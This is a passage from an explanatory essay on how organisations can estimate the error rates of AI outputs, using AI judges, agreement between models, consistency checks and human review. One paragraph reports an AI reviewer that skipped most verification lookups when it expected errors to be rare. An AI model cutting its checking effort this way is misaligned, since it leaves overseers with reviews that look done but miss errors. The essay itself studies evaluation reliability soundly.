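These ratios are optimistic. They assume that people can calibrate the judge on an ideal mix of right and wrong outputs, but nobody knows which outputs are wrong before checking them. They also ignore the cost of running the judge. When Choi and colleagues included it, each of the six successful pairs saved money only if a human mark cost more than a threshold that ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs.

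The ratios also understate how much work AI judges in general can save, because they apply only to the Rogan-Gladen correction. With PPI++, the share of human marks that a judge can save is roughly the square of the correlation between its marks and the human ones. The county's judge has a correlation of 0.51, so it saves up to 0.51² = 26% of the marks, though it doubles the work under Rogan-Gladen. In large samples, PPI++ can't do worse than ignoring the judge, so it might have produced modest savings for some of the 50 unsuccessful pairs.

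Most studies that found savings used methods of this kind. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems on six collections for which people had already scored every translation. Combining a few human scores with automatic ones consistently gave narrower confidence intervals for the difference between systems than using the human scores alone. With one AI-based metric, intervals based only on its scores were very narrow, but contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that combined both kinds of score contained it close to 95% of the time.

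Even a metric that tends to give bad translations high scores can save work, because the weight can be negative. But Gao and colleagues found that the usual test can give too many false positives when there are few human scores, partly because the same scores are also used to set the weight. For such cases, they recommend a permutation test, which relies less on large-sample approximations.

How much human checking a judge can replace also depends on how accurate it is compared with the system it judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge's marks are right no more often than the system's answers, no unbiased method that samples outputs uniformly can cut the number of human marks needed by more than half. People have to measure the judge's mistakes to correct for them, and if those mistakes are at least as common as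 the system's, measuring them is not much easier than measuring the system's errors directly.

In tests by Dorner and colleagues, an AI judge more than halved the number of human marks needed only when a leading model judged a much weaker one or, in one case, when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. In the earlier studies they reviewed, adding a judge rarely helped more than collecting 50% more human marks would have. They expect larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

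An organisation that uses its best model for the work and a similar one as the judge should therefore not expect to cut human checking by more than about half. The savings could be much smaller if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. The organisation can measure the correlation on a pilot sample before it pays for a million judgements. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating how many human marks the full audit would need.

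A judge may not be necessary. Choi and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 state its confidence in each answer, and used this only to divide the answers into groups for stratified sampling. They simulated 5,000 audits with 200 human marks each. When each group received marks in proportion to its size, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points. A plain random sample of 200 would give about 2.8, so using the confidence scores reduced the error about as much as adding roughly a quarter more marks would. Knowing the best possible division in advance would have reduced the error only to 2.41. Splitting the marks equally among the groups raised it to 4.56, because most answers were in one or two groups, which received too few marks.

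### When AI labels go into a regression

Economists increasingly use AI models to label records, then use the labels to explain outcomes such as pay. The overall error rate is a poor measure of how much labeling errors distort the results, because false positives and misses affect them differently.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 job adverts are for remote work. A model finds 700 of these, misses 300, and wrongly flags 180 of the other 9,000. Of the 880 flagged adverts, 20% aren't for remote work. Of the 9,120 unflagged adverts, only 3% are. If the errors are random, the measured pay gap between remote and other jobs shrinks by about 24%, mostly because of the 180 false positives. Reading a sample of the flagged adverts would reveal the problem.

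Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found the opposite in 35,618 LinkedIn adverts that a small language model had labelled. The model flagged fewer than 1% of supposedly non-remote jobs as remote, and someone who read those adverts found that most of the jobs were remote. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs that it caught. It tended to catch short adverts that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once, which were often for better-paid jobs. As a result, the regression estimated the pay gap between remote and non-remote jobs at about 9%, but the corrected estimate was about 15%.

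A rough calculation that ignores the regression's other variables shows how this happens. Assume that non-remote jobs pay 0 on average and remote jobs pay 14, in hundredths on the logarithmic scale that economists use for pay. If the remote jobs that the model missed pay 8 more than those it caught, the caught jobs average 9.6 and the missed ones 17.6. About 13% of all adverts are remote, so the missed jobs make up nearly 8% of the unflagged group and raise its average to 1.3. The measured gap is then 9.6 − 1.3 = 8.3, close to the 8.6 that Farahat found without correction.

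Labelling more adverts would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. In 200 samples that Farahat redrew from the data, the uncorrected 95% interval never contained the corrected value. Removing the misses eliminated the bias, but removing the false positives left it in place. Reviewers who checked only the flagged records, as is usual, would therefore have approved these labels.

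The remedy is to audit both groups, with extra reading in the parts of the unflagged group where remote jobs are most likely to be. This takes a lot of reading, because a single reading may have to represent 300 adverts. Farahat also recommends using two readers, giving them a written rule, and hiding the pay from both. When one reader could see the salary, the link between pay and a remote label was about three times as steep as in a blind reading, though the evidence for that difference is only suggestive. However, deleting every sentence that mentioned pay also removed the reference to remote work in 6% to 12% of adverts.

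### Labels with a guaranteed error rate

The county can use a corrected average to learn how many of its verdicts are wrong, but the wrong verdicts remain in the archive. To get a usable set, people have to replace some of the AI's verdicts. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a method for deciding which ones. The method can guarantee, for example, that with 95% probability at most 5% of the final verdicts are wrong.

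The AI labels everything and gives each label an uncertainty score, and experts then label a random sample. For each cut-off score, the sample gives an upper bound on the share of the whole collection that has a score below the cut-off and a wrong AI label. The method raises the cut-off until this bound exceeds 5%. Experts label everything from that point upwards, and the rest keep the AI's labels. The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor, but experts then have to label much more.

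In the earlier example, correcting all 50,000 of the county's low-confidence verdicts left 9,500 errors, or 0.95% of the archive. A random sample of about 2,000 would probably be enough to show that the error rate is below 1.5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take more than 200,000 checks, because the true rate is so close to 1%. The guarantee also covers only the overall error rate, so the remaining errors could all be of the most harmful kind.

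Candès and colleagues tested the method with a 5% limit on collections that experts had already labelled:

| Task | Errors with AI labels alone | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 38% | 14% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 18% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 25% | 28% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 22% | 60% |

The error rate stayed below 5% in at least 95% of the 1,000 repetitions of each experiment. The simpler rule of sending experts every label with an uncertainty of 10% or more saved more work on the text tasks, but left 10% of the headline labels and 7% of the misinformation labels wrong. It stayed within the 5% limit on the news articles, but nobody could have known in advance which tasks it would fail on.

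The AI mislabeled photographs about as often as headlines, but the method saved twice as much work on the photographs, probably because the uncertainty scores better separated right labels from wrong ones. Adding a second model can also save more work. For the news articles, using GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. The saving rose to 42% when the researchers trained a program to choose between the two models for each article and re-estimate the uncertainty.

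*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to three levels, with a cheap model for easy items, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and people for the rest. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the cost of labelling by 78.5% compared with having experts label everything, with errors below 5%. The guarantee covers new items of the same kind as those used to set the cut-offs. A county that sets its cut-offs on typed deeds from the 1950s would therefore need a new sample before using them on handwritten deeds from the 1920s.

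## Can errors be estimated with no trusted answers at all?

The corrections for an AI judge's errors all depend on people marking a sample of outputs correctly. For some work nobody can do that, so a checker can only compare outputs with one another.

Software testers faced this problem long before anyone used AI judges. They usually check a program's output against the correct output, which comes from a source they call a **test oracle**. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that many programs have no usable oracle, since people often write a program because they don't know the answer. For example, engineers who need software to calculate the stresses in a new bridge can't look up the correct values.

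One remedy is to have several teams independently write the program from the same specification, run all the versions on the same inputs and investigate any differences. **N-version programming** also treats the majority's output as correct. Another remedy is **metamorphic testing**, which means running a single program on related inputs and checking whether the outputs relate as they should.

### Relations that right answers must satisfy

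Metamorphic testing is easy to apply to AI. Suppose a county runs 1,000 randomly chosen deeds through its system twice, once as scanned and once with the attached maps and tax forms moved to the front. The order of the attachments doesn't affect whether a deed contains an unlawful clause. If the verdict changes for 40 deeds, one of the two verdicts on each must be wrong, so at least 40 of the 2,000 verdicts (2%) are wrong. In general, the error rate across the two runs is at least half the share of deeds whose verdict changed.

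A tool that checks pairs of legal provisions for conflicts should give the same answer in either order, because if A conflicts with B then B conflicts with A. Suppose the tool reports 200 conflicts when it reads each pair in one order and 180 in the other, with 150 pairs on both lists. Its answers differ on 50 + 30 = 80 pairs, and one of the two answers for each of those pairs must be wrong, so it made at least 80 mistakes. Some may be false alarms and others missed conflicts.

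A checker can test a scientific analysis by changing the units of the data. If an AI system finds that a diet lowers weight by 11 pounds, it should find a loss of 5.0 kilograms, with the same p-value, after the checker converts the data. A different p-value would point to a mistake, such as a cut-off that the system wrote into its code in pounds.

None of these tests needs a right answer, but somebody has to check that the relation holds. Reordering a bundle of deeds, for example, could change the right verdict if a later deed cancels an earlier one. The tests also give only a lower limit on the error rate, because a system that flags nothing passes all the tests on deeds and provisions.

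### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Comparing several judges seems to promise more, namely an estimate of the error rate itself. Suppose three judges mark the same deeds as lawful or unlawful. Assume that each judge has a fixed chance of being right, which is the same for lawful and unlawful deeds, and that the judges err independently. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a₁ and a₂,

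agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

The quantity 2a − 1 is a judge's edge over guessing, which is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for a perfect judge. One agreement rate can't determine two edges, but three judges have three agreement rates and three edges. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include judge 1, and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair, cancels the other judges' edges:

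(edge of judge 1)² = (2 × agreement₁₂ − 1) × (2 × agreement₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2 × agreement₂₃ − 1).

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 86% of the deeds, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%, the square of judge 1's edge is 0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48 = 0.81. Judge 1's edge is therefore 0.9 and its accuracy is 95%. The other equations then give accuracies of 90% for judge 2 and 80% for judge 3, without anyone knowing the right verdict on any deed.

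The square root could also be −0.9, which would make the accuracies 5%, 10% and 20%. Judges who are nearly always wrong agree just as often as judges who are nearly always right, so the checker has to assume the judges do better than guessing.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a more general method, for medical records in which the patient's true response is unavailable. The method gives each judge separate error rates for each true category, so a judge can be good at recognising unlawful deeds and poor at recognising lawful ones. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates as if that guess were right. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

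More accurate judges get more weight in this calculation. Suppose the 95% judge calls a deed unlawful and the other two call it lawful. If half of all deeds are unlawful, the odds that this deed is unlawful are (95 ÷ 5) × (10 ÷ 90) × (20 ÷ 80), or about 0.53 to 1, a probability of 35%. The majority is still more likely to be right, but only with a probability of 65%.

In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) list the model's assumptions: every item has one true category, a judge's chance of giving each answer depends only on that category, and the judges' answers are independent once the category is fixed. The model therefore cannot account for a smudged deed that misleads everyone. Pullin and colleagues also note that the original algorithm often estimates implausible error rates of exactly 0% or 100%. Their software starts from a weak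 assumption that each judge is right 60% of the time, which also rules out most mirror-image solutions.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two judges can be enough to estimate error rates without trusted answers, if both mark the same two groups of items. When each judge answers yes or no, there are four possible combinations of answers. Their shares add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers. The six numbers from both groups match the six unknowns: each judge's false positive and false negative rates, and the share of items in each group for which the correct answer is yes. The method requires that this share differs between the groups, that each judge has the same error rates in both, and that the judges' errors are independent given the correct answer.

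Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results for 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The match is encouraging, but it covers only missed cases, and checking the estimates required trusted answers. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but it isn't clear that two skin tests qualify.

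A county might try the method with typed and handwritten deeds, if unlawful clauses are more common in one group. But an AI judge probably makes more mistakes on handwriting, which would violate the assumption that error rates are equal in both groups.

### Do separate checkers make separate mistakes?

All these estimates assume that errors are independent. The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with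 those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Many of the shared faults were errors of reasoning. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The programmers' backgrounds varied, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing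 it.

In the experiment, comparing two versions would still have exposed about 98% of one program's failures. By the published counts, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while two programs picked at random both failed on about 13. If the programs had failed independently, both would have failed on only about 0.4, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the undetected failures by a factor of more than 30. The question has become practical again because AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program, as *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out.

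Language models learn from much of the same text, so one would expect them to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on those questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.

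Other studies measure the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models err on exactly the same items. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough estimates of quantities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 among three models over 568 forecasting questions, and puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

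*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. The average correlation between the models was 0.391, from which Kohli calculates that the nine supplied as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges.

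Most of the evidence suggests that models' errors overlap more as capability grows. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after allowing for company, architecture and size. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Five small open-weight models averaged 66% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91–93% accurate, with a correlation of 0.56. Using judges from different companies didn't help, since leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with each other. One exception was a different set of 300 pairs, on which the Gemini models' errors were hardly more correlated than the small models'.

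Leading models shared far fewer errors with small models, with a correlation of 0.07. But the small models are much less accurate, and a mixed panel of eleven models scored 91.5%, slightly below the 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

### What shared errors do to the estimate

Take three judges that are each 92% accurate. If they err independently, each pair agrees on 85.3% of the deeds, and the calculation correctly returns an error rate of 8%. Now give their errors the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. Each pair then agrees on 93.5%, because the judges often make the same mistake, and the calculation treats this extra agreement as extra accuracy. In general, for judges with equal error rates,

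estimated error × (1 − estimated error) = (1 − correlation) × true error × (1 − true error).

When errors are rare, the estimate is roughly the true error rate multiplied by (1 − correlation). With a correlation of 0.56, the estimate therefore misses more than half of the errors. The county would estimate that about 34,000 of a judge's million verdicts (3.4%) are wrong, when the true number is 80,000.

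The results are stranger if only two of the judges share errors. Suppose the county uses two AI models and a clerk, each with an 8% error rate, and only the models' errors are correlated.

| Three judges, each wrong on 8% of deeds | Error rates estimated from agreement |
|---|---|
| All independent | 8% each |
| All pairs correlated at 0.56 | 3.4% each |
| Two models correlated at 0.56, independent clerk | 3.4% for each model, 12.2% for the clerk |

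The clerk looks more than three times as error-prone as the models only because the clerk makes different mistakes. A county that acted on these figures might dismiss the clerk, its only independent judge. Medical statisticians studied such distortions long before AI judges existed, for example in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994).

With three judges, three agreement rates determine three accuracies exactly, so the model usually fits perfectly even if its assumptions are false. The Dawid-Skene model has the same problem with three judges on yes-or-no items, because it has seven unknowns and the data provide only seven independent facts. More judges make some checks possible but don't remove shared errors. In Kohli's tests, the Dawid-Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to correlation.

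The measured correlations are also uncertain, because they depend on reference answers that may be wrong. Suppose 5% of the reference answers in a test are wrong, and each of three judges independently errs on 3.3% of the items. When a judge correctly answers an item with a wrong reference answer, the test counts an error. All three judges will then appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.56, which is what Hossain and colleagues found. In that case the 3.4% estimate from agreement would be almost exactly right, and the apparent correlation would come from the wrong reference answers.

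Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong reference answers, but on their small models, which make so many errors that a few faulty answers hardly matter. Accurate models make fewer real errors, so faulty reference answers account for a larger share of their apparent errors. This could partly explain why overlap appears to grow with capability. Kohli's reference answers were the majority views of 100 people, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the panel's "errors" may be defensible. But faulty answers can't explain all of the overlap. Kim and colleagues found more overlap between models from the same company than between other pairs of similar accuracy, and a wrong answer key would affect both kinds of pair alike. Knight and Leveson also traced shared failures to particular mistakes in the code.

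Comparing more models can't by itself show how often they are wrong. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if models' errors may depend on each other in any way, their answers put no limits on the true share of positive items. Suppose ten models all flag the same 10% of deeds. They may all be right, or they may all be reacting to a harmless phrase and missing the unlawful deeds. The true share of unlawful deeds could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, even if we assume that unlawful deeds are at least as likely to be flagged as lawful ones.

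Some newer methods, such as the one in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), try to model the dependence between judges, but they have to assume its form. Outside evidence about the errors is more useful. Suppose the county knows that the flags catch at least 90% of unlawful deeds and wrongly mark at most 5% of the others. If 10% of deeds are flagged, then at most 10% ÷ 0.9 = 11.1% of deeds are unlawful, and at least (10% − 5%) ÷ (100% − 5%) = 5.3% are. But someone has to classify a sample of deeds correctly to learn those two error rates.

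Even pairwise correlations between models' errors aren't enough to determine how often a whole panel fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) ran 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3%. Some of the 17 may be faults in the reference answers or the grading, since an earlier version of Chen's grader had understated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. If the models' answers to these problems really are wrong, no vote among the 67 could have corrected them.

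### Consistency checks on models that may outperform people

People may also be unable to mark an AI system's answers because it is better at the task than they are. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for sets of answers that can't all be right, whatever the truth is. A chess engine gave opposing valuations to positions equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then worsen, but a record can't worsen. An AI model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to their criminal history.

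Anyone who understands the rule can spot such a contradiction, even if they can't play chess well or forecast anything. The contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

When a model's answers are probabilities, a checker can also measure how badly they contradict each other. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. A ticket that pays $1 if a given candidate loses should then cost 40 cents. Someone who buys one ticket against each candidate pays 80 cents and gets back at least $1, because at least one of them must lose. The guaranteed profit of 20 cents measures the inconsistency before anyone has voted. Paleka, Tramèr and others later scored forecasting models this way and found that the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign of accuracy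 on questions that won't be settled for years.

Consistency is still only a sign of accuracy, because a forecaster that gives two candidates 70% and 30% is just as consistent as one that gives them 30% and 70%. Agreement within a panel of judges has the same weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a common measure of disagreement that is zero whether all the judges are right or all of them are wrong.

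The value of a consistent result depends on which mistakes the test could have exposed. Suppose the county's system flags every deed that contains the word "race". It will give the same verdicts whatever order the pages are in, and it will wrongly flag deeds that use the word only to cancel an old racial covenant. To catch this, a checker could add a harmless sentence about a mill race, the channel that carries water to a mill, to some unflagged deeds and see whether the system flags them. A system that flags nothing would also pass this test, but it would fail if the checker added an unlawful clause.

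## How well do people review work they have no experience of?

Apart from the consistency tests, every method so far depends on people marking a sample of outputs correctly. If reviewers overlook errors, a larger sample doesn't help, because they will overlook about the same share of errors in 3,000 outputs as in 300. Nobody knows how large that share is for new work. The best evidence comes from familiar jobs in which people search for something rare, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in X-rays.

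### People miss more when there is less to find

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the **low-prevalence effect**.

Radiologists in one study missed more cancers when cancer was rare, even in their normal work, where experts might be more careful than volunteers in a laboratory. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists in an American hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The added cases had invented names, and no radiologist reported recognising one. They raised the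 share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, so that half the cases they saw had cancer, and missed 12%.

The 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic were all detectable. All six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings, because the laboratory readers also knew that they were in a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

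People can be much worse at spotting very rare targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of rounds of Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for 78 illegal items. Players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The most harmful kind of AI error may be just as rare, even if errors in general are not.

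*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, but they were about as good at telling targets from everything else. The increase in the evidence they wanted was large, but the published average is probably too high because small studies tended to find bigger effects. Inattention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses to it.

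Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect between professionals and novices, so years of practice would not have protected reviewers from it. The effect was also stronger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Reviewers of new work rarely find out, so they may be less prone to it. But in some tasks that involve sorting borderline cases, people without feedback do the opposite and widen their definition of a target as targets become rarer. A reviewer who hardly ever finds a serious error may therefore start to count trivial ones, which is another reason to keep the written standard at hand.

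### Why a more accurate AI is harder to review

As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so reviewers probably catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 12% to 30%. (The radiologists' miss rate rose by that much, but over a larger drop in prevalence.)

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
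| True error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 12% | 30% |
| Error rate that reviewers report | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| Error rate after reviewers' corrections | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The newer system is still the better choice, since it leaves a quarter as many errors after review. But the reported error rate falls almost thirteenfold while the true rate falls tenfold, so the audit makes the improvement look larger than it is. Reviewers also do the same amount of reading but find only 7 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 88.

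When errors are rare, reviewers may reasonably wonder whether to keep checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-written summaries of company results and could look up any line of the companies' statements. When the error rate was 2%, the reviewer looked up nothing in three cases out of four. When the true error rate was 30% but the researchers told it 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. People have the same reason to save effort when they expect few errors, though the experiment didn't measure their behavior.

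The remaining errors are probably also less obvious, because developers and users notice and fix the obvious ones first. An early system might misread "1926" as "7926", which is easy to spot, while a later one might overlook a clause on page 40 that cancels one on page 2.

### Relying on the AI's answer

Reviewers of AI work usually see the AI's answer before forming their own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that can result from **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. People may follow wrong advice or miss problems that the system didn't flag.

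The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many review tools let people accept an output with one click but require a written reason to reject it. An organisation that wants reviewers' real judgements should make accepting and rejecting take equal effort, for example by asking for a reason in both cases.

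People don't automatically defer to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification on their own, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. One group switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases, and the other in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

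Those rates may be lower than in ordinary review, because the participants had to commit to an answer first. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance. It also found that an explanation from the AI can make people rely on the AI more, unless checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. The identification experiment covered only the first kind of mistake. It didn't test whether people overlook something the AI never mentioned, which is the bigger danger when an AI searches a large archive.

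Workers in Epoch AI's July 2026 survey used two thirds of AI outputs with little or no editing, including 6% that they didn't change at all. Someone who makes a minor edit has opened the document, but may not have checked its facts.

Some reviewers don't have time to review work well. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe organisations in New Zealand where someone with no expertise can generate a 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and send it to an expert, who then needs hours to correct it. By their estimate, reviewers used to do about 20% of the work on a document and now do more than 80%. Some reviewers "let it go" when they can't keep up. These are impressions from an industry panel, not measurements, but a checker should know how many minutes reviewers spent on each output before relying on their marks.

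### Correcting for what reviewers miss

If an organisation knows what share of errors its reviewers catch, it can correct their result. Suppose they catch 70% of errors, never call a right output wrong, and report an error rate of 2%. Then

true error rate = reported rate ÷ catch rate = 2% ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.9%.

In an archive of a million verdicts, about 28,600 would be wrong instead of the reported 20,000.

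False alarms, by contrast, make the reported error rate too high. If the reviewers also call 1% of right outputs wrong, the Rogan-Gladen formula used earlier for AI judges gives (2% − 1%) ÷ (70% − 1%) ≈ 1.4%, half the estimate without false alarms. When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate matters because it applies to so many right outputs. False alarms are easier to remove than missed errors. If reviewers mark 300 outputs and report 2% as wrong, an adjudicator has only six to reread, but finding the errors they missed would mean rereading the other 294.

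**Double review** estimates the catch rate by having two people check the same outputs independently. Suppose the first finds 21 errors in 1,000 outputs, the second finds 20, and 14 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 14 of the second's 20, which suggests a catch rate of 70% and about 30 errors in all. As with any capture-recapture estimate, the estimated catch rate is too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

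Shared misses seem to be common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues showed that when one of two searchers misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which a second reader didn't. With new work, two reviewers may well have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a catch rate from double review is best treated as a maximum.

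In a **repeat review**, the same person marks some outputs again after a few weeks, without knowing which ones are repeats. If they miss 30% of errors through momentary lapses, a second reading should catch 70% of those, bringing the total caught to 91%. If they miss 30% because they don't recognise those errors, they will miss them again. *Errors in visual search* found both patterns. People missed clearly visible targets almost at random, but were more likely to miss the same hard-to-see ones repeatedly. Repeat review is therefore better at revealing lapses in care than gaps in the reviewer's knowledge.

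**Planted errors** let a checker measure a reviewer's catch rate without a second opinion, because the checker already knows the right answers. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 60% to 79%. A reported error rate of 2% then corresponds to a true rate between about 2.5% and 3.3%, before allowing for sampling error in the 2% itself. The checker should also plant correct outputs that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.

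### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airport security has perhaps more experience with this method than any other field. In **threat image projection**, a computer adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was planted. In the European Union, screeners who detect too few of the planted images have to take extra training.

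In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threat images seen by 728 screeners at one airport over four years, to find how many each screener must see before differences in scores mostly reflect skill rather than luck. About 100 images per screener were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners, at least while the average detection rate was below 90%. That is adequate for comparing groups, but decisions about individuals require at least 80%, which took 214 images on average. An organisation that only wants its reviewers' average catch rate can pool their results and plant far fewer errors per person.

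Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real prohibited items in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle the items past them. But the screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the planted images, so the planted images are on average too easy.

One reason may be that some of the projected images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for images projected onto bags. The equivalent in an archive of deeds would be a planted error that no AI would make. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones, a reported error rate of 2% means a true rate of 3.3%,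 not the 2.9% calculated from the planted errors.

Planting many errors also changes what the test measures, because errors become more common. To keep 100 planted errors to 1% of what reviewers see, a checker would have to spread them over about 10,000 outputs. Hiding 30 among 300 is much quicker, but reviewers will soon notice that errors are common and become more alert than usual. Evans and colleagues avoided this by inserting their 100 cases over nine months.

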